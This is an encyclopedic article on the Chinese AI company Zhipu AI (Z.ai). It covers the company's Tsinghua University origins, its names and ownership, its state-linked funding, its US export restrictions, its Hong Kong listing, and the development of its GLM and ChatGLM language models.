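# Zhipu AI (Z.ai): its Tsinghua origins, state backing, US Entity List designation and public listing

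## The company, its names and the institutions around it

Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, is a Beijing company that develops large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019. It has since raised money from private investors and from funds tied to Chinese city governments, and its customers include governments and state-owned enterprises. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to it in January 2025. On 8 January 2026, it became the first of China's large-model start-ups to go public, listing in Hong Kong.

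Zhipu's models are called GLM, for General Language Model. The newest, GLM-5.4, reached subscribers to the company's coding service on 23 November 2026. According to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), it accepts images as well as text and can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

Zhipu sells these models in two ways. In on-premise deployment, it installs and adapts a model on the customer's own computers, which suits banks and ministries that will not let their data leave their premises. In cloud-based deployment, the model runs on servers that Zhipu owns or rents, and customers pay by subscription or by the volume of text processed. On the cloud side, Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* reports that revenue from Zhipu's open platform and programming interface grew more than 27-fold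 in the first half of 2026. By mid-November the platform had over ten million developers, which *港股智谱涨超12%*, a news item carried by 证券时报, compares with China's roughly ten million programmers. The comparison overstates Zhipu's reach, since a developer account need not belong to a paying customer or to anyone in China.

Zhipu's market value is volatile. Its shares closed at HK$319 on 24 November 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *GLM-5.4 之后，智谱离赚钱近了吗？*. Zhipu's monthly return to the exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists about 487.6 million shares, which puts the company's value at roughly HK$156 billion, or US$20 billion. Ten days later the shares were up more than 12% after 15 minutes of trading, but 马 (2026), in *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*, reported that they closed only a little over 2% higher. In June, Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, had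 reported a market value more than six times the November figure.

Zhipu is one of the "six tigers", the press's name for a group of Chinese start-ups that also includes Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. All of them compete with much larger technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and with DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Leads among these companies do not last long. On 3 December 2026, ten days after GLM-5.4 came out, MiniMax released a model called M4, and 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) credited it with first place among open models on several tests of software engineering and web development. Zhipu's best evidence of a strong position is usage. 证券时报 cites figures from Databricks, an American data company, according to which GLM models accounted for over 60% of the tokens that went through open-weight models up to 2 November.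 The figures cover one platform and exclude closed models, so they cannot rank Chinese AI companies as a whole, but they are good evidence that Zhipu is near the front of the open-weight developers.

### The names

The company has had one Chinese name, with a small amendment, and several English ones.

| Name | When | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. (北京智谱华章科技有限公司) | From 2019 | Legal name at the founding |
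| Zhipu AI | Abroad until July 2025; "Zhipu" (智谱) remains current in China | Trade name |
| Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited | From 2025 to 8 July 2026 | English corporate name at the time of the listing |
| Z.ai | From July 2025 | International brand |
| Z.AI Co., Ltd. | From 8 July 2026 | Present English corporate name |

The amended Chinese name adds two characters, 股份, meaning "joint stock". A mainland company must become a joint-stock company before it can offer shares to the public, and Zhipu had done so by the time it listed. "Knowledge Atlas" is a loose translation of *zhipu*, whose characters mean something like "wisdom" and "chart".

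The Hong Kong companies registry confirmed the company's latest English name, Z.AI Co., Ltd., on 8 July 2026, and the label on the trading screen changed from KNOWLEDGE ATLAS to Z.AI on 17 July, according to the company's notice to shareholders, *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026). The Chinese name and the stock code, 2513, did not change. Anyone looking for the company's documents has to search under several names. The American export rule of January 2025 names Beijing Zhipu Huazhang, the accounts for 2025 appear as Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, and filings since July 2026 use the new name.

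### How a Chinese university produces a company

Tsinghua is a public university under China's Ministry of Education. Its professors receive public salaries, and the university ordinarily owns inventions they make as part of their work.

Chinese universities used to run businesses. Tsinghua owned a majority of the chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, and Peking University backed Founder, a computer and publishing-software group. Both groups later defaulted on large debts. In 2018 the central government told universities to shed or close companies that had little to do with teaching and research.

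The 2015 version of China's Law on Promoting the Transformation of Scientific and Technological Achievements lets a university decide for itself whether to sell a patent, license it, or exchange it for shares in a company. At least half of the proceeds must go to the people who did the work. Professors may own part of a spin-out and, with the university's permission, work for it part-time. Their former students often make up the first staff. A holding company usually manages any shares the university keeps.

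A university spin-off like Zhipu has often received much public money before its first sale, through salaries, grants and computing time, but this need not give any official a say in how it is run. Its lasting ties to the university are often personal. Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua professor and one of Zhipu's founders, was a non-executive director of the company in July 2026.

### State-linked funds, minority stakes and control

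A state-linked fund is an investment fund that a Chinese government body or state-owned company owns or mainly finances. A private fund with a small government stake does not count. A city that wants an AI industry will often put money into a state-linked fund, sometimes alongside banks, insurers or private investors, and a manager then uses the fund to buy shares in start-ups.

The city usually wants more than a financial return. It may ask the start-up to open a local subsidiary, hire locally and pay tax there. Many funds also had rules requiring the manager to invest some multiple of the city's contribution locally. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to stop setting up funds to attract businesses. So a city can invest in a company as a matter of ordinary local economic policy, without any interest in what the company's models do.

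An investor can also own shares in Zhipu without controlling it. Under Chinese company law, an ordinary resolution of a joint-stock company needs more than half of the votes at the shareholders' meeting, while a merger, a change of capital or an amendment to the articles of association needs two thirds. If all 487.6 million shares Zhipu had at the end of November 2026 were voted, an investor would need about 244 million to pass an ordinary resolution alone and about 163 million to block a merger. The Hong Kong exchange uses a lower threshold, treating anyone with 30% of the votes, or with the power to choose most of the board, as a controlling shareholder. At Zhipu, the controlling shareholder is a group of founders, managers and holding entities who have agreed in writing to vote their shares together, so a fund with 3% cannot outvote them.

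Shareholding percentages may not fully show who controls Zhipu, for two reasons. First, several state-linked funds might vote as a bloc, although funds from different cities answer to different governments, which compete for the same companies. Second, a contract can give a small shareholder rights out of proportion to its stake. In 2021 a state-controlled entity bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and obtained a seat on its board. Investors in unlisted start-ups, state or private, also commonly negotiate vetoes or a right to sell their shares back, though most such rights lapse when the company lists. The articles of association and the board therefore need to be examined too.

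### The Entity List, open weights and H shares

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may send items covered by the Export Administration Regulations without a licence. These items include American goods, software and technology, and some foreign products that contain American parts or are made with American technology, so the restriction can also apply to sellers in places such as Taiwan or Singapore. For some parties, including Zhipu, the department applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant one. Unlike full sanctions, the listing does not freeze assets or forbid Americans to buy the company's services, own its shares or download its models, though separate Treasury rules cover American investment in Chinese AI. For a developer of language models, the main loss is lawful access to the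 most powerful American chips and the servers that contain them.

Zhipu publishes many of its models as open weights, which anyone can download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Releasing them lets anyone run the model on their own machines, train it further on their own data, or sell access to it. Open-weight models are not fully open source, because the training data and much of the training code usually stay private. Since July 2025 Zhipu has released its GLM models under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

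A developer that gives away its model's weights loses less business than one might expect. According to 张, GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters, the same as GLM-5. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming card has about 32. Most people who want to use such a model will pay someone else to run it, and Zhipu hopes to win that business, but any cloud company can host the same files. Zhipu also cannot withdraw a release once people have copies, and for the same reason an American export rule has little effect on who uses the model.

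H shares are Hong Kong-traded shares of a company incorporated in mainland China. An investor who buys Zhipu's H shares owns part of the Beijing company itself, under Chinese company law. Alibaba and Tencent instead listed in Hong Kong through holding companies registered in the Cayman Islands.

The November return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*, shows about 263.1 million H shares and 224.5 million unlisted shares, which nobody can trade on the exchange. The market value of HK$156 billion includes both at the H-share price; the H shares alone are worth about HK$84 billion. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* (2026), dated 1 June, sets out the board's proposal to issue A shares, which trade in yuan on a mainland exchange, and list them on Shanghai's market for technology companies. A Shanghai listing would open the company much more fully to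 mainland savers and state investors.

### Four meanings of "state-backed"

People who call Zhipu "state-backed" may mean any of four things. Each requires different evidence, and one can be true of a company without the others.

Public research money is the mildest form of state backing. It covers the grants, salaries and equipment that paid for the work behind a product, and it appears in the acknowledgements of scientific papers and in companies' reported grant income. It can give a firm a head start of years, but it gives the government no vote. Google's founders developed their search method at Stanford while a project with US National Science Foundation money supported their research, and few people would call Google state-backed for that reason.

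State shareholders are easier to establish, because a prospectus has to identify the main owners. They contribute cash and give other investors some reassurance. What they can demand in return depends on the votes and contract rights described above. State-linked money has also come from outside China. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, joined a Zhipu funding round in 2024.

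State customers influence a developer through revenue. A ministry or state-owned bank that buys a model has no formal say in the company, but a developer that depends on such contracts will build what those buyers want and avoid offending them. Tender notices and sales figures are the evidence for this influence, and the state's share of total revenue matters more than the existence of a contract. OpenAI, for example, won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and did not come under the American government's control.

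Political direction is the most serious meaning and the hardest to document. Some of what looks like direction is regulation that applies regardless of ownership. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The stronger claim is that officials choose a company's managers, set its research tasks or use it as an instrument of policy abroad. Governments seldom publish such instructions, so a lack of documents is weak evidence against direction and hardly any evidence for it.

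A single event can be hard to place among the four. On 1 December 2026, according to a news item in 证券时报, Zhipu signed a cooperation agreement with the data subsidiary of China Unicom, a telephone company that the central government controls. They signed it at a forum in Beijing whose title, a political slogan, translates as "national chips, national models, national use". The agreement itself concerns joining Zhipu's models to Unicom's computing infrastructure, and the news item does not mention who will pay whom. Unicom may be a customer, or it may be renting Zhipu the servers.

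## 2006–2020: from a Tsinghua research group to a company

Zhipu's founders spent more than a decade building search tools for scientists before they trained a large language model. They worked in Tsinghua's computer science department, in the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), which studies how to turn ordinary text into data that a computer can search.

Much of the group's work was on knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts that each link two things by a named relation. For example, software that holds the facts "Tang Jie works at Tsinghua University" and "Tsinghua University is in Beijing" can infer that Tang works in Beijing, even if no document states it. People can also inspect and correct individual facts. However, somebody has to decide in advance which relations to record, and the software that extracts facts from text misses or garbles many of them. A language model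 doesn't need predefined relations, but it is much harder to trace where its answers came from.

One of KEG's graphs, XLORE, combined facts from Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. The bibliography of *中国人工智能发展报告*, a report on Chinese AI research, lists a 2013 paper on XLORE. Its ten authors include Li Juanzi, Tang Jie and a "P. Zhang", who is very probably Zhang Peng, now Zhipu's chief executive. So three of the founders had most likely been working together for at least six years when they started the company.

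### AMiner

Tang began AMiner, a search engine for finding researchers, in March 2006, the year he received his doctorate from Tsinghua. It was originally called ArnetMiner. A search for a topic returns a ranked list of people who work on it, with their employers, papers and co-authors.

Tang, Li Juanzi and four colleagues described the system in a 2008 conference paper that researchers still cite, as in *Supervised Link Prediction in Co-Authorship Networks Based on Author Node-Based Features* (2025). The software first finds a researcher's home page and picks out details such as job title, employer and education. It then adds publications from existing catalogues. These include DBLP, a free index of computer science papers, and the Association for Computing Machinery's library, according to *Impact of the Query Set on the Evaluation of Expert Finding Systems* (2018).

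The next step, name disambiguation, is to decide which papers belong to which person. This is hard because hundreds of researchers publish as "Wei Wang". AMiner groups papers that appear to have the same author, based on signs such as a shared co-author or a citation from one to the other. Finally, it estimates each person's topics from what they have written and where they published it, so a search can find an expert whose papers never use the exact search term. By 2008 the team had extracted 448,470 profiles.

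These profiles, papers and links make up a knowledge graph of the research world, and software can infer further links from it. *Web of Scholars* (Chi and Xia, 2022) describes a later system of the same kind, designed to infer who supervised whom. Recruiters would find this useful, but the inference can be wrong, since two people who publish together for four years may just be colleagues.

It is also hard to check whether such a system finds the right experts. One test set in *Impact of the Query Set on the Evaluation of Expert Finding Systems* uses AMiner data on 996,110 people and about 1.1 million documents, but its list of known experts has only 1,269 names in 13 topics. AMiner's team compiled that list from web searches, so a high score partly measures how closely a system's results match a web search engine's. According to *Comparing Retrieval Methods for Academic Advisor Discovery*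 (2026), AMiner works at a very large scale and does not suit a student who wants a doctoral adviser at one of a few chosen universities.

About 30 million people have used AMiner since 2006, according to Caixin Global's *This Trio Is Charting the Course for China's Leading AI Developer* (2026). That total is cumulative, and many of those people may have visited only once. The evidence of use is firmer for computer scientists, who download AMiner's data for their own experiments. *Recent Advances and Trends in Research Paper Recommender Systems* (2025), a survey of software that suggests papers to read, reports that about 11% of the studies it covers used an AMiner dataset. One AMiner dataset contains about 2.1 million papers, 1.7 million authors and 8 million citations.

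Who paid for AMiner is less clear. In papers from those years, KEG's researchers thanked the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the state's main funder of basic research, for grants. Industry was also involved, as Su Zhong, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, worked at IBM's research laboratory in Beijing. AMiner's total cost has not been disclosed, nor has how much of it came from the university, grants and companies. Public research money certainly helped produce the expertise on which Zhipu began, but outsiders cannot calculate how much it contributed.

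### The founding

The founders set up Zhipu in June 2019, three months after the government made it easier for universities to transfer their inventions. The law treats these inventions as state assets, and Caixin Global's *100% Ownership to the Team* (2024) explained that many scholars therefore feared being accused of losing state property if they sold an invention cheaply or the business failed. In March, the finance ministry dropped the requirement that universities get approval for such transfers from it or from the ministry that oversees them. The new rule would have made a spin-off simpler to approve, though there is no evidence that it prompted this one.

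The company came into being on 11 June 2019 with a registered capital, the sum its owners commit to put in, of RMB 10 million. Its prospectus gives these founding stakes:

| Shareholder | Stake | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Lianpai | 49.38% | A partnership that Liu Debing controlled and about 93% of which he owned |
| Tang Jie | 21.97% | Tsinghua professor who began AMiner |
| Huakong Technology Transfer | 11.99% | A company that handles transfers of Tsinghua technology |
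| CAS Star | 10.67% | A venture capital fund |
| Li Juanzi | 4.00% | Tsinghua professor and specialist in knowledge graphs |
| Liu Debing | 0.80% | Now chairman |
| Xu Bin | 0.80% | Computer scientist at KEG |
| Zhang Peng | 0.40% | Now chief executive |

Tang was the scientific leader and is now chief scientist. Zhang had joined KEG in 2005 after his master's degree and took charge of turning research into products. Liu came from outside the group. He had a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and joined Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. Caixin Global describes his role as "capital operations", which means raising money and managing shareholders.

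Li was part of the founding team through her research on knowledge graphs, according to the newsletter Turing Post. Little is on record about what Xu did for the company. Zhipu also counts Wang Shaolan, who owned about 4% of Lianpai, as a founder.

Tang was the best-known founder, but Liu initially controlled 50.18% of the company through his own stake and Lianpai's, enough to pass an ordinary resolution alone. The two professors, Tang and Li, held about 26% between them. The founders later agreed to vote together.

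### What Tsinghua gave and what it received

The corporate history in the prospectus covers ownership but includes no licence, patent sale or price for anything that came from Tsinghua. Zhipu now owns AMiner, but the date and terms of the transfer are undisclosed.

Neither Tsinghua nor its asset-management company appears among the founding shareholders under its own name. If the university received shares, it probably did so through Huakong Technology Transfer. Tsinghua University (2026) names Huakong, alongside its own research office, as the body that handled the technology transfer to another start-up. Zhipu classes Huakong as an "independent third party". In a Hong Kong prospectus this means that a shareholder has no relevant connection to the company's directors or largest owners, so Huakong could still have held its shares for the university's benefit. (Two investment funds with Huakong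 in their names, which bought shares in later rounds, answer to a private investor, Zhang Yang.)

Judging by the percentages, Tsinghua may have exchanged technology for a 40% stake in the company and passed 70% of that stake on to the inventors. The five founders who held shares in their own names had 27.97% of the company between them, and Huakong had 11.99%. Together they held about 40%, split 70 to 30. This is an inference from arithmetic, and the founders could have arrived at the same split in another way.

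Because Zhipu issued new shares to investors, Huakong's stake would have shrunk to about 3% by December 2025 even if it sold nothing. Tsinghua's financial interest in Zhipu was therefore small by the time of the listing, and it carried few votes.

Tsinghua has been much more open about its dealings with Infinigence AI, a company founded in May 2023 that makes AI models run faster, than about those with Zhipu. In December 2023, the university licensed patents to Infinigence for RMB 3 million. In March 2025, it exchanged technology valued at RMB 99.9 million for shares in the company, according to Tsinghua University. No comparable statement on Zhipu has come to light.

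The gap in the record matters because a professor cannot simply take an invention to a company. *从产业落地到出海* (李, 黄 and colleagues, 2026), a guide for technology companies by lawyers at Han Kun, advises any company that works with a professor to check who owns results that came out of university duties, grants or equipment. It warns that investors and foreign customers will ask the same question, because a company that does not control its technology may be unable to keep using or improving it.

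This risk to Zhipu has probably faded. In January 2019, before the company existed, Tsinghua put KEG's XLORE on a free public platform, along with a graph of word meanings called HowNet and a science and technology information service, according to Xinhua's *Chinese university unveils open platform for AI knowledge computing* (2019). Free access does not necessarily include a right to commercial use. But Zhipu's business now depends on language models that it began to develop in 2020, after it had become a separate company, so a flaw in its title to AMiner would do limited damage.

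Zhipu disclosed one exchange of technology for shares, which was not with Tsinghua. In 2021 Beijing Chuangxin Zhiyuan Technology received 5% of Zhipu's enlarged capital for intellectual property appraised at about RMB 20.4 million. "Zhiyuan" is the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute supported by the city government. Tang was the academy's vice director of academics at the time, as well as a Tsinghua professor, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. If the technology came from the academy, as the name suggests, Tang had an interest on both sides of the deal, because he helped lead the institute that was selling and owned a large part of the company that was buying. An independent appraisal is the usual protection in such a case, but it helps only if the appraiser can find a fair price, which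 is difficult for new technology that nobody has yet sold.

### First products

At first Zhipu sold products that AMiner had made possible. *Zhipu AI*, an entry in the business directory Craft, lists tools for analysing research fields, matching and assessing talent, and writing reviews of academic papers. The directory is a weak source with no clear date, and it mixes in later products such as digital presenters, but the research tools it lists are what one would expect from AMiner's owners.

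Some of these tools are for science and technology intelligence, which means tracking a field's papers and patents to see which topics are growing and who leads them. The others are for talent search, which means finding people with particular expertise, for example to hire them or to have them review a grant application. The natural customers are research ministries, universities, city governments that want to attract scientists, and the research departments of large companies. There is no public record of which of them bought from Zhipu in 2019 and 2020 or how much they paid.

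Zhipu's valuation rose from RMB 407 million to RMB 700 million between its first two funding rounds. In its prospectus, Zhipu attributes the rise to steady revenue from its knowledge-graph products and to its researchers' having started to train language models. They started after OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, when Zhipu went "all-in on large models", in the words of Caixin Global's summary.

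The change was less abrupt than it may seem, since KEG had spent years extracting meaning from very large collections of text and had students who knew how to run experiments at that scale. AMiner helped less directly, because a model cannot learn to write from a database of authors and citations.

### The ties that remained

Tang and Li kept their professorships after helping to found the company. A Knowledge Atlas Technology filing of 19 December 2025, shortly before the listing, names Liu as chair of the board, Zhang as an executive director and Li as a non-executive director. Tang is not on the board.

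This division of labour fits Tsinghua's rules, as set out in *清华大学技术转移实践与探索* (2022), the university's slide presentation on how it transfers technology. Teachers may not normally serve as a company's legal representative or senior manager, and need the university's permission and must take leave to do so. With approval, they may work as a chief scientist, adviser or director, as long as their university work does not suffer. Tang's and Li's posts are both in this second group.

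Another rule says that when Tsinghua puts technology into a start-up in exchange for shares, neither the university nor its teachers may become the controlling shareholder. Tang and Li both belong to the group of founders that controls Zhipu. This would break the rule only if Tsinghua had taken shares in Zhipu this way and had applied the rule in 2019, three years before the presentation, and neither condition has been established.

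Under the same rules, the standing committee of the university's Communist Party committee decides on any exchange of technology worth RMB 8 million or more for shares, which takes about 84 days. This gives the Party no say in how the company later uses the technology. Tsinghua started 280 spin-offs between 2015 and 2021, so an approval of this kind would not set a company apart as a political project.

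The university and the company are hardest to tell apart in their research. Slides on the ChatGLM chatbot for a 2024 conference, hosted on KEG's Tsinghua website, present the group's academic papers and Zhipu's products as a single programme under the heading "Our Plan since 2019", and include an invitation to try the chatbot. Papers on the GLM models have had authors from both institutions, and some of the students among them went on to work for Zhipu. Others became competitors, including Yang Zhilin, a co-author of the first GLM paper, who later founded Moonshot AI.

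Zhipu also gives some interns a financial stake. When it listed, 16 full-time interns, whom it classed as consultants and algorithm experts, were partners in one of its two employee shareholding vehicles. As partners they share in the gains, but Liu casts the votes. They wrote code and helped train models that handle both images and text. The prospectus does not name their universities.

At least once, Zhipu acquired Tsinghua research by buying a company instead of hiring the researchers. In September 2023 it agreed to pay about RMB 73 million for the 95% of Beijing Lingxin Intelligent that it did not already own. The sellers included Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua professor who works on chatbots. There is no evidence that Tsinghua and Zhipu had a formal joint laboratory in these years, and they may not have needed one because they had so many people in common.

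### Benefits and conflicts of interest

李 and colleagues point out that a university can offer a young company early tests of its technology, laboratory equipment and trained people. This arrangement let Zhipu start with a working product, 13 years of data and a team whose members knew each other well. Most start-ups have to pay for all of this with investors' money.

The university also gains. A company can raise the money to train large models, which few university departments could afford, and students get to work on systems that people use. Tsinghua's 2022 rules let it keep only 15% of the income from a transfer and leave the rest to the department and the research team, which gives professors a strong reason to commercialise their work.

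Owning shares can also give supervisors a reason to put the company first. At the listing price of HK$116.20, Tang's direct stake was worth about HK$3.1 billion and Li's about HK$390 million. Doctoral students depend on their supervisor for a research topic, references and a degree. If the supervisor owns shares on this scale, a student may find it hard to turn down a project that mainly helps the company, or to publish a result that would help a competitor. There is no public evidence that this has happened at KEG, but students in that position seldom complain in public, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that it hasn't.

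Tsinghua's main safeguards are the approval of outside posts and continued checks on them after a transfer. These can limit how much time a professor spends at a company, but they have much less effect on research topics, which professors largely choose themselves.

Readers of KEG's research face a related problem, because the group also builds tests that compare Zhipu's models with those of its competitors. AgentBench, which Tang and colleagues published in 2023, measures how well language models carry out tasks such as using a database or shopping on a website. On that test, OpenAI's GPT-4 came first and Zhipu's small ChatGLM models finished far behind. The team also released the test, so other laboratories could run it and check the scores.

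## 2021–2023: GLM research becomes a product

Zhipu's language models grew out of Wu Dao, a research programme that Tang Jie led at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-funded institute where he was a vice director. In an interview published as *Wudao 2.0* (2022), he said the project officially started in September or October 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. He had conceived it at Tsinghua in 2018.

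### Wu Dao

BAAI presented the first version of Wu Dao in March 2021 as four models. Wen Hui generated text and images, Wen Lan matched images with text, Wen Yuan specialised in Chinese, and Wen Su predicted the structure of proteins. Wu Dao 2.0 followed in June with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Feng reported at the time that it surpassed Google's and OpenAI's models.

Wu Dao 2.0's parameter count makes it look more capable than it was. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *GLM-130B* that the 1.75-trillion-parameter model was sparse. It had 480 "experts", and a model of this kind uses only a few of its experts on each token, while GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token. Within a year, some of the same researchers were trying to match GPT-3 with a model less than a tenth the size of Wu Dao 2.0, which they would hardly have done if Wu Dao 2.0 had already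 beaten it.

More than a hundred researchers from Tsinghua, Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on Wu Dao. Zhipu's known part in it was small. It worked with BAAI and Xiaoice, a chatbot company that began inside Microsoft, to develop Hua Zhibing, a "virtual student" based on Wu Dao that enrolled in Tsinghua's computer science department in June 2021. Tsinghua University writes that Tang's team created Zhipu to develop uses for Wu Dao and similar tools, but the company is more than a year older than Wu Dao, so it is more accurate to say that Wu Dao gave it a new line of business.

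### How GLM learns

Wen Hui included a training method called GLM. Any language model learns from an enormous number of small prediction exercises, and GLM differs from OpenAI's GPT models in the kind of exercise. Du, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *GLM*, introduced the method, which works like this on the sentence "The old cat slept on the warm mat":

1. The software picks some spans, or runs of consecutive words, at random. Suppose it picks "cat" and "the warm".
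2. It replaces each span with a single blank, whatever the span's length. The sentence becomes "The old ___ slept on ___ mat."
3. It shuffles the spans. Suppose "the warm" now comes first.
4. The model fills that blank from left to right. It can see the whole damaged sentence, including the words after the blank. It predicts "the", then uses "the" to help predict "warm", and then predicts a marker that means the blank is finished.
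5. The model turns to the other blank. It can now see "the warm" as well, and it predicts "cat" and another end marker.
6. The software checks how much probability the model gave to each correct word and adjusts the parameters to increase it.

If we ignore the end markers, the model's probability for the full answer is P(the | damaged sentence) × P(warm | damaged sentence, the) × P(cat | damaged sentence, the warm). Training raises the logarithm of this product, averaged over many texts and random orders of the blanks. In practice, the units are tokens, and the blanks average three tokens each and cover about 15% of a text, less than in this example.

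The model also receives two numbers for each hidden token, one for the position of its blank in the sentence and one for its place inside the blank. A blank takes up one position regardless of how many tokens it replaces, so the input doesn't show how many are missing and the model has to learn when to stop.

A GPT model predicts each word from the words before it. In "The old cat slept on a mat", it has to predict "cat" from "The old", which could just as well lead to "man" or "house". GLM can also use "slept on a mat" to predict the missing word. BERT, a Google model from 2018, uses the words on both sides too, but it predicts each hidden word separately, so its predictions for neighbouring words may not fit together.

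However, when Du and colleagues trained a model only on short blanks, it could not continue a text at all. They therefore added a second training task, close to ordinary next-word prediction, in which a single blank hides between half and all of a passage. The resulting model could write, but it predicted text less well than a GPT model of the same size and needed about 25% more parameters to come close.

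GLM's advantage was in language understanding. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of this ability, it averaged 77.0, against 72.0 for a BERT model of the same size trained on the same data. When the spans were not shuffled, GLM's average fell to 68.5. All of these models were small, with at most 515 million parameters, so the results left open whether the method would help at the scale of GPT-3.

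### GLM-130B

In December 2021, researchers at KEG decided to build a model at least as good as GPT-3, in Chinese as well as English, that other people could download. They chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size just fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's 40-gigabyte A100 chips.

Zeng and colleagues recall that no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large model and let them give it away. On 26 April 2022, Zhipu agreed to provide the computing power. Training ran from 6 May to 3 July on 768 A100 chips in 96 servers and used about 442 megawatt-hours of electricity. The US government did not yet restrict A100s. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $2 per chip-hour, 60 days on those machines would have cost roughly $1.1 million to $2.2 million.

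In that time the model processed 400 billion tokens, about half Chinese and half English. Most of the English came from the Pile, a public collection of text. Most of the Chinese came from WuDaoCorpora, which BAAI had assembled for Wu Dao, and the team added 250 gigabytes from Chinese forums, encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites. Filling blanks accounted for 95% of the training tokens, and tasks with written instructions for the rest. In 70% of the blank-filling exercises, the model had to fill a long blank at the end of the text, so most of GLM-130B's training was already close to GPT-3's.

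More than 30 trial runs failed before the real one. A common failure was a "loss spike", in which the model's error suddenly jumps and may never recover. The team traced many of the spikes to two causes. Some values inside the model grew too large for the 16-bit numbers that held them, so the researchers used 32-bit numbers for that step. The layer that converts tokens into numbers was also receiving abnormally large corrections, so they cut these to a tenth. The second fix came from CogView, an image generator that was part of Wen Hui.

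Chips also broke down at random. One trial ran for a week before the researchers found that a mistake in their code had matched inputs with the wrong answers. In the final run, they discovered an error in the instruction data after 20,000 steps. The error rate also spiked three times late in training, but the model recovered.

While it was short of computing power in March, the team also tried Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910, and got its training code to run on them. It still did the full training of GLM-130B on Nvidia chips. *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM*, a slide presentation by Tang (2023), reports that CodeGeeX, a related model for writing computer code, was trained on more than 1,000 Huawei chips. Chinese hardware was therefore usable for some of this work by 2022, though adapting the software to it took considerable effort.

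Zeng and colleagues compared the finished model with GPT-3:

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| LAMBADA: guessing the last word of a passage | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| BIG-bench-lite: 24 varied tasks, with no worked examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, with three worked examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |

GLM-130B's lead over GPT-3 on MMLU is tiny. Its large lead on BIG-bench-lite nearly disappears when both models are given a few examples, and the team suspected that instruction tasks in GLM-130B's training had helped it when it was given none. These results suggest that GLM-130B was about as good as GPT-3. *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stanford University researchers reached much the same result in their own tests in November 2022.

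This was a considerable achievement for a university group and a three-year-old start-up, but GPT-3 was already two years old. The scores are now only of historical interest. By June 2024 Zhipu had a model about a fourteenth of the size, with 9 billion parameters, that scored 74.7 on MMLU.

The team released the weights in August 2022 under a restrictive licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License*. It allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited military use and anything that might undermine China's "national security and national unity". The licensor could revoke permission, and disputes would go to a court in Haidian, the Beijing district where Tsinghua is. By Tang's count, about 1,000 organisations in 70 countries, including Google, Stanford and Huawei, had asked to use the model by March 2023. Many of these requests may have led to little use.

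### ChatGLM

GLM-130B could complete a text but was bad at doing what people asked. One of Tang's examples is the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. Neither GPT-3 nor GLM-130B gave a satisfactory answer without careful wording.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed that further training could improve this considerably. The GLM team had already begun training its model to follow instructions, and now adopted the two methods OpenAI had used. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from examples of requests with good answers. For the first ChatGLM models, the developers wrote most of these examples themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer.

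The first result, ChatGLM-130B, went online on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. It was at first available only in a closed test, according to a timeline in slides from Tsinghua University (2023). On the same day, the team released the weights of a much smaller model, ChatGLM-6B, which attracted far more attention than the team had expected.

ChatGLM-6B had 6.2 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, it needed only 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on an ordinary gaming computer. It was trained on about a trillion tokens, more than twice as many as GLM-130B, but still did poorly in Zeng and colleagues' later tests. It scored 25.2% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, and solved 1.5% of a set of primary-school maths problems and none of the programming tasks. People most likely wanted it because it was free, chatted fluently in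 Chinese and worked on hardware they already owned.

The team replaced it quickly:

| Model | Release date | MMLU | Primary-school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 14 March 2023 | 25.2 | 1.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 25 June 2023 | 45.2 | 25.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (base version) | 27 October 2023 | 61.4 | 72.3 |

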